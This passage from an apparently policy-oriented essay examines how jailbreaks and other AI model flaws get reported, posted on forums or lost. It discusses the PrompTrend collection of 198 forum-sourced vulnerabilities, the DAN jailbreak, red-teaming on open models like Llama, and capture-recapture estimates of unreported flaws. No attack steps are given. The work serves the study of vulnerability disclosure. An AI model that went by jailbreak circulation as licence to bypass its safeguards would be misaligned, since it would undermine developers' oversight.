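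Much of the rest goes to online forums. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 language model vulnerabilities from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X between January and May 2025. They argue that users often find and refine attacks weeks or months before these appear in formal security assessments. DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a famous early jailbreak, circulated widely before academics or companies formally analyzed it. In the FLARE-AI paper, Longpre and colleagues say people post on forums partly because official channels are hard to find, and add that people sometimes post jailbreaks irresponsibly.

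Unlike a private report, a public post reaches attackers and the developer on the same day, and it may leave out the model version or failure rate that triage staff need. But the developer can still find the post, especially if it monitors the forums where testers post, so the finding isn't lost.

We can learn much less from the collection about other flaws, because Gasmi and colleagues searched for posts using security vocabulary and then used a language model to judge their relevance to security. Complaints that a chatbot gives careless medical advice, or is ruder to people who write in dialect, would probably not have passed the filter even if thousands of people had posted them.

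Researchers can also avoid account bans by switching to a downloadable model such as Llama 2. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues noted that most red-teaming research concentrated on Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's. Researchers had reasons besides fear to choose Llama, since a downloaded model doesn't change and lets them inspect its internal workings, which good experiments often require. But the same researchers said they would rather test systems with millions of users.

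How much this matters depends on the flaw. If a jailbreak works on many models, a researcher who finds it in Llama has probably learned something about ChatGPT too, and can warn OpenAI without breaking its rules. Researchers can't use Llama to find flaws in a product's filters, search tool or memory, such as the memory flaw Rehberger found, because the downloaded model doesn't include those features. As companies add more features around their models, a larger share of flaws will exist only in products that require an account.

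For jailbreaks, then, friction seems mostly to divert findings to papers, forums and open models. The flaws most likely to be lost are those that bring the finder no reward and have no obvious outlet, such as the pharmacist's. Legal risk may have little to do with those losses. At the 2024 DEF CON trial, nobody risked a ban and the organizers offered cash, yet most participants filed no report under their own names. This inference rests on indirect evidence, and it could be wrong if people with unglamorous findings are using the feedback buttons and the companies are reading what they send.

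### Why the missing reports are hard to count

The researchers who petitioned the Copyright Office couldn't name a project that the law had stopped. This may be because testers who give up leave no record, or because there were few such projects. Companies rarely publish the reports they reject, and some bounty agreements forbid testers to describe even the accepted ones.

Surveys can't fully show how much friction suppresses reports. As Gamero-Garrido and colleagues point out, someone may drop a project for several reasons at once and be unable to say how much each contributed. A tester might be short of time, doubtful that the company would reply and slightly worried about losing an account. The people who gave up earliest may not think of themselves as testers, and so would never receive the questionnaire.

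One partial remedy is a method biologists use to estimate animal populations by checking how many animals from one sample turn up again in another. Suppose a developer had received 120 jailbreak reports during the five months that Gasmi and colleagues studied, and 24 of them matched jailbreaks among the 198 in their collection. The developer would then have received reports of about 12% of the jailbreaks circulating online. If its 120 reports were also about 12% of all the jailbreaks people had found, the total would be around 990, and nearly 700 of those would be in neither collection.

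The estimate assumes that reporting a flaw has no effect on whether someone posts it, which is doubtful. People who post a jailbreak may do so instead of reporting it, which would make the overlap too small and the estimated total too large. The method also can't count flaws whose finders would never tell anybody, because those flaws had no chance of appearing in either collection. Only the developers could attempt the calculation, since they hold the reports.

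Comparing companies over time would test deterrence more directly. HackerOne's customers choose whether to adopt its AI safe harbor, so HackerOne could compare the change in the number of AI flaw reports after adoption with the change over the same period at similar companies that didn't adopt it. This would account for the general rise in reports written with AI tools. The comparison should use changes rather than totals because the companies that adopted the safe harbor were probably friendlier to testers already.

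If reports rose faster at the adopters, particularly reports from first-time testers, legal fear had been holding some testers back. If nothing changed, fear may have mattered less than critics think, or testers may not have noticed the badge. Neither result would be much evidence about account bans, because HackerOne's text contains no promise about accounts. Measuring the effect of bans would require a large developer to start reinstating suspended testers and publish how the number of reports changed.
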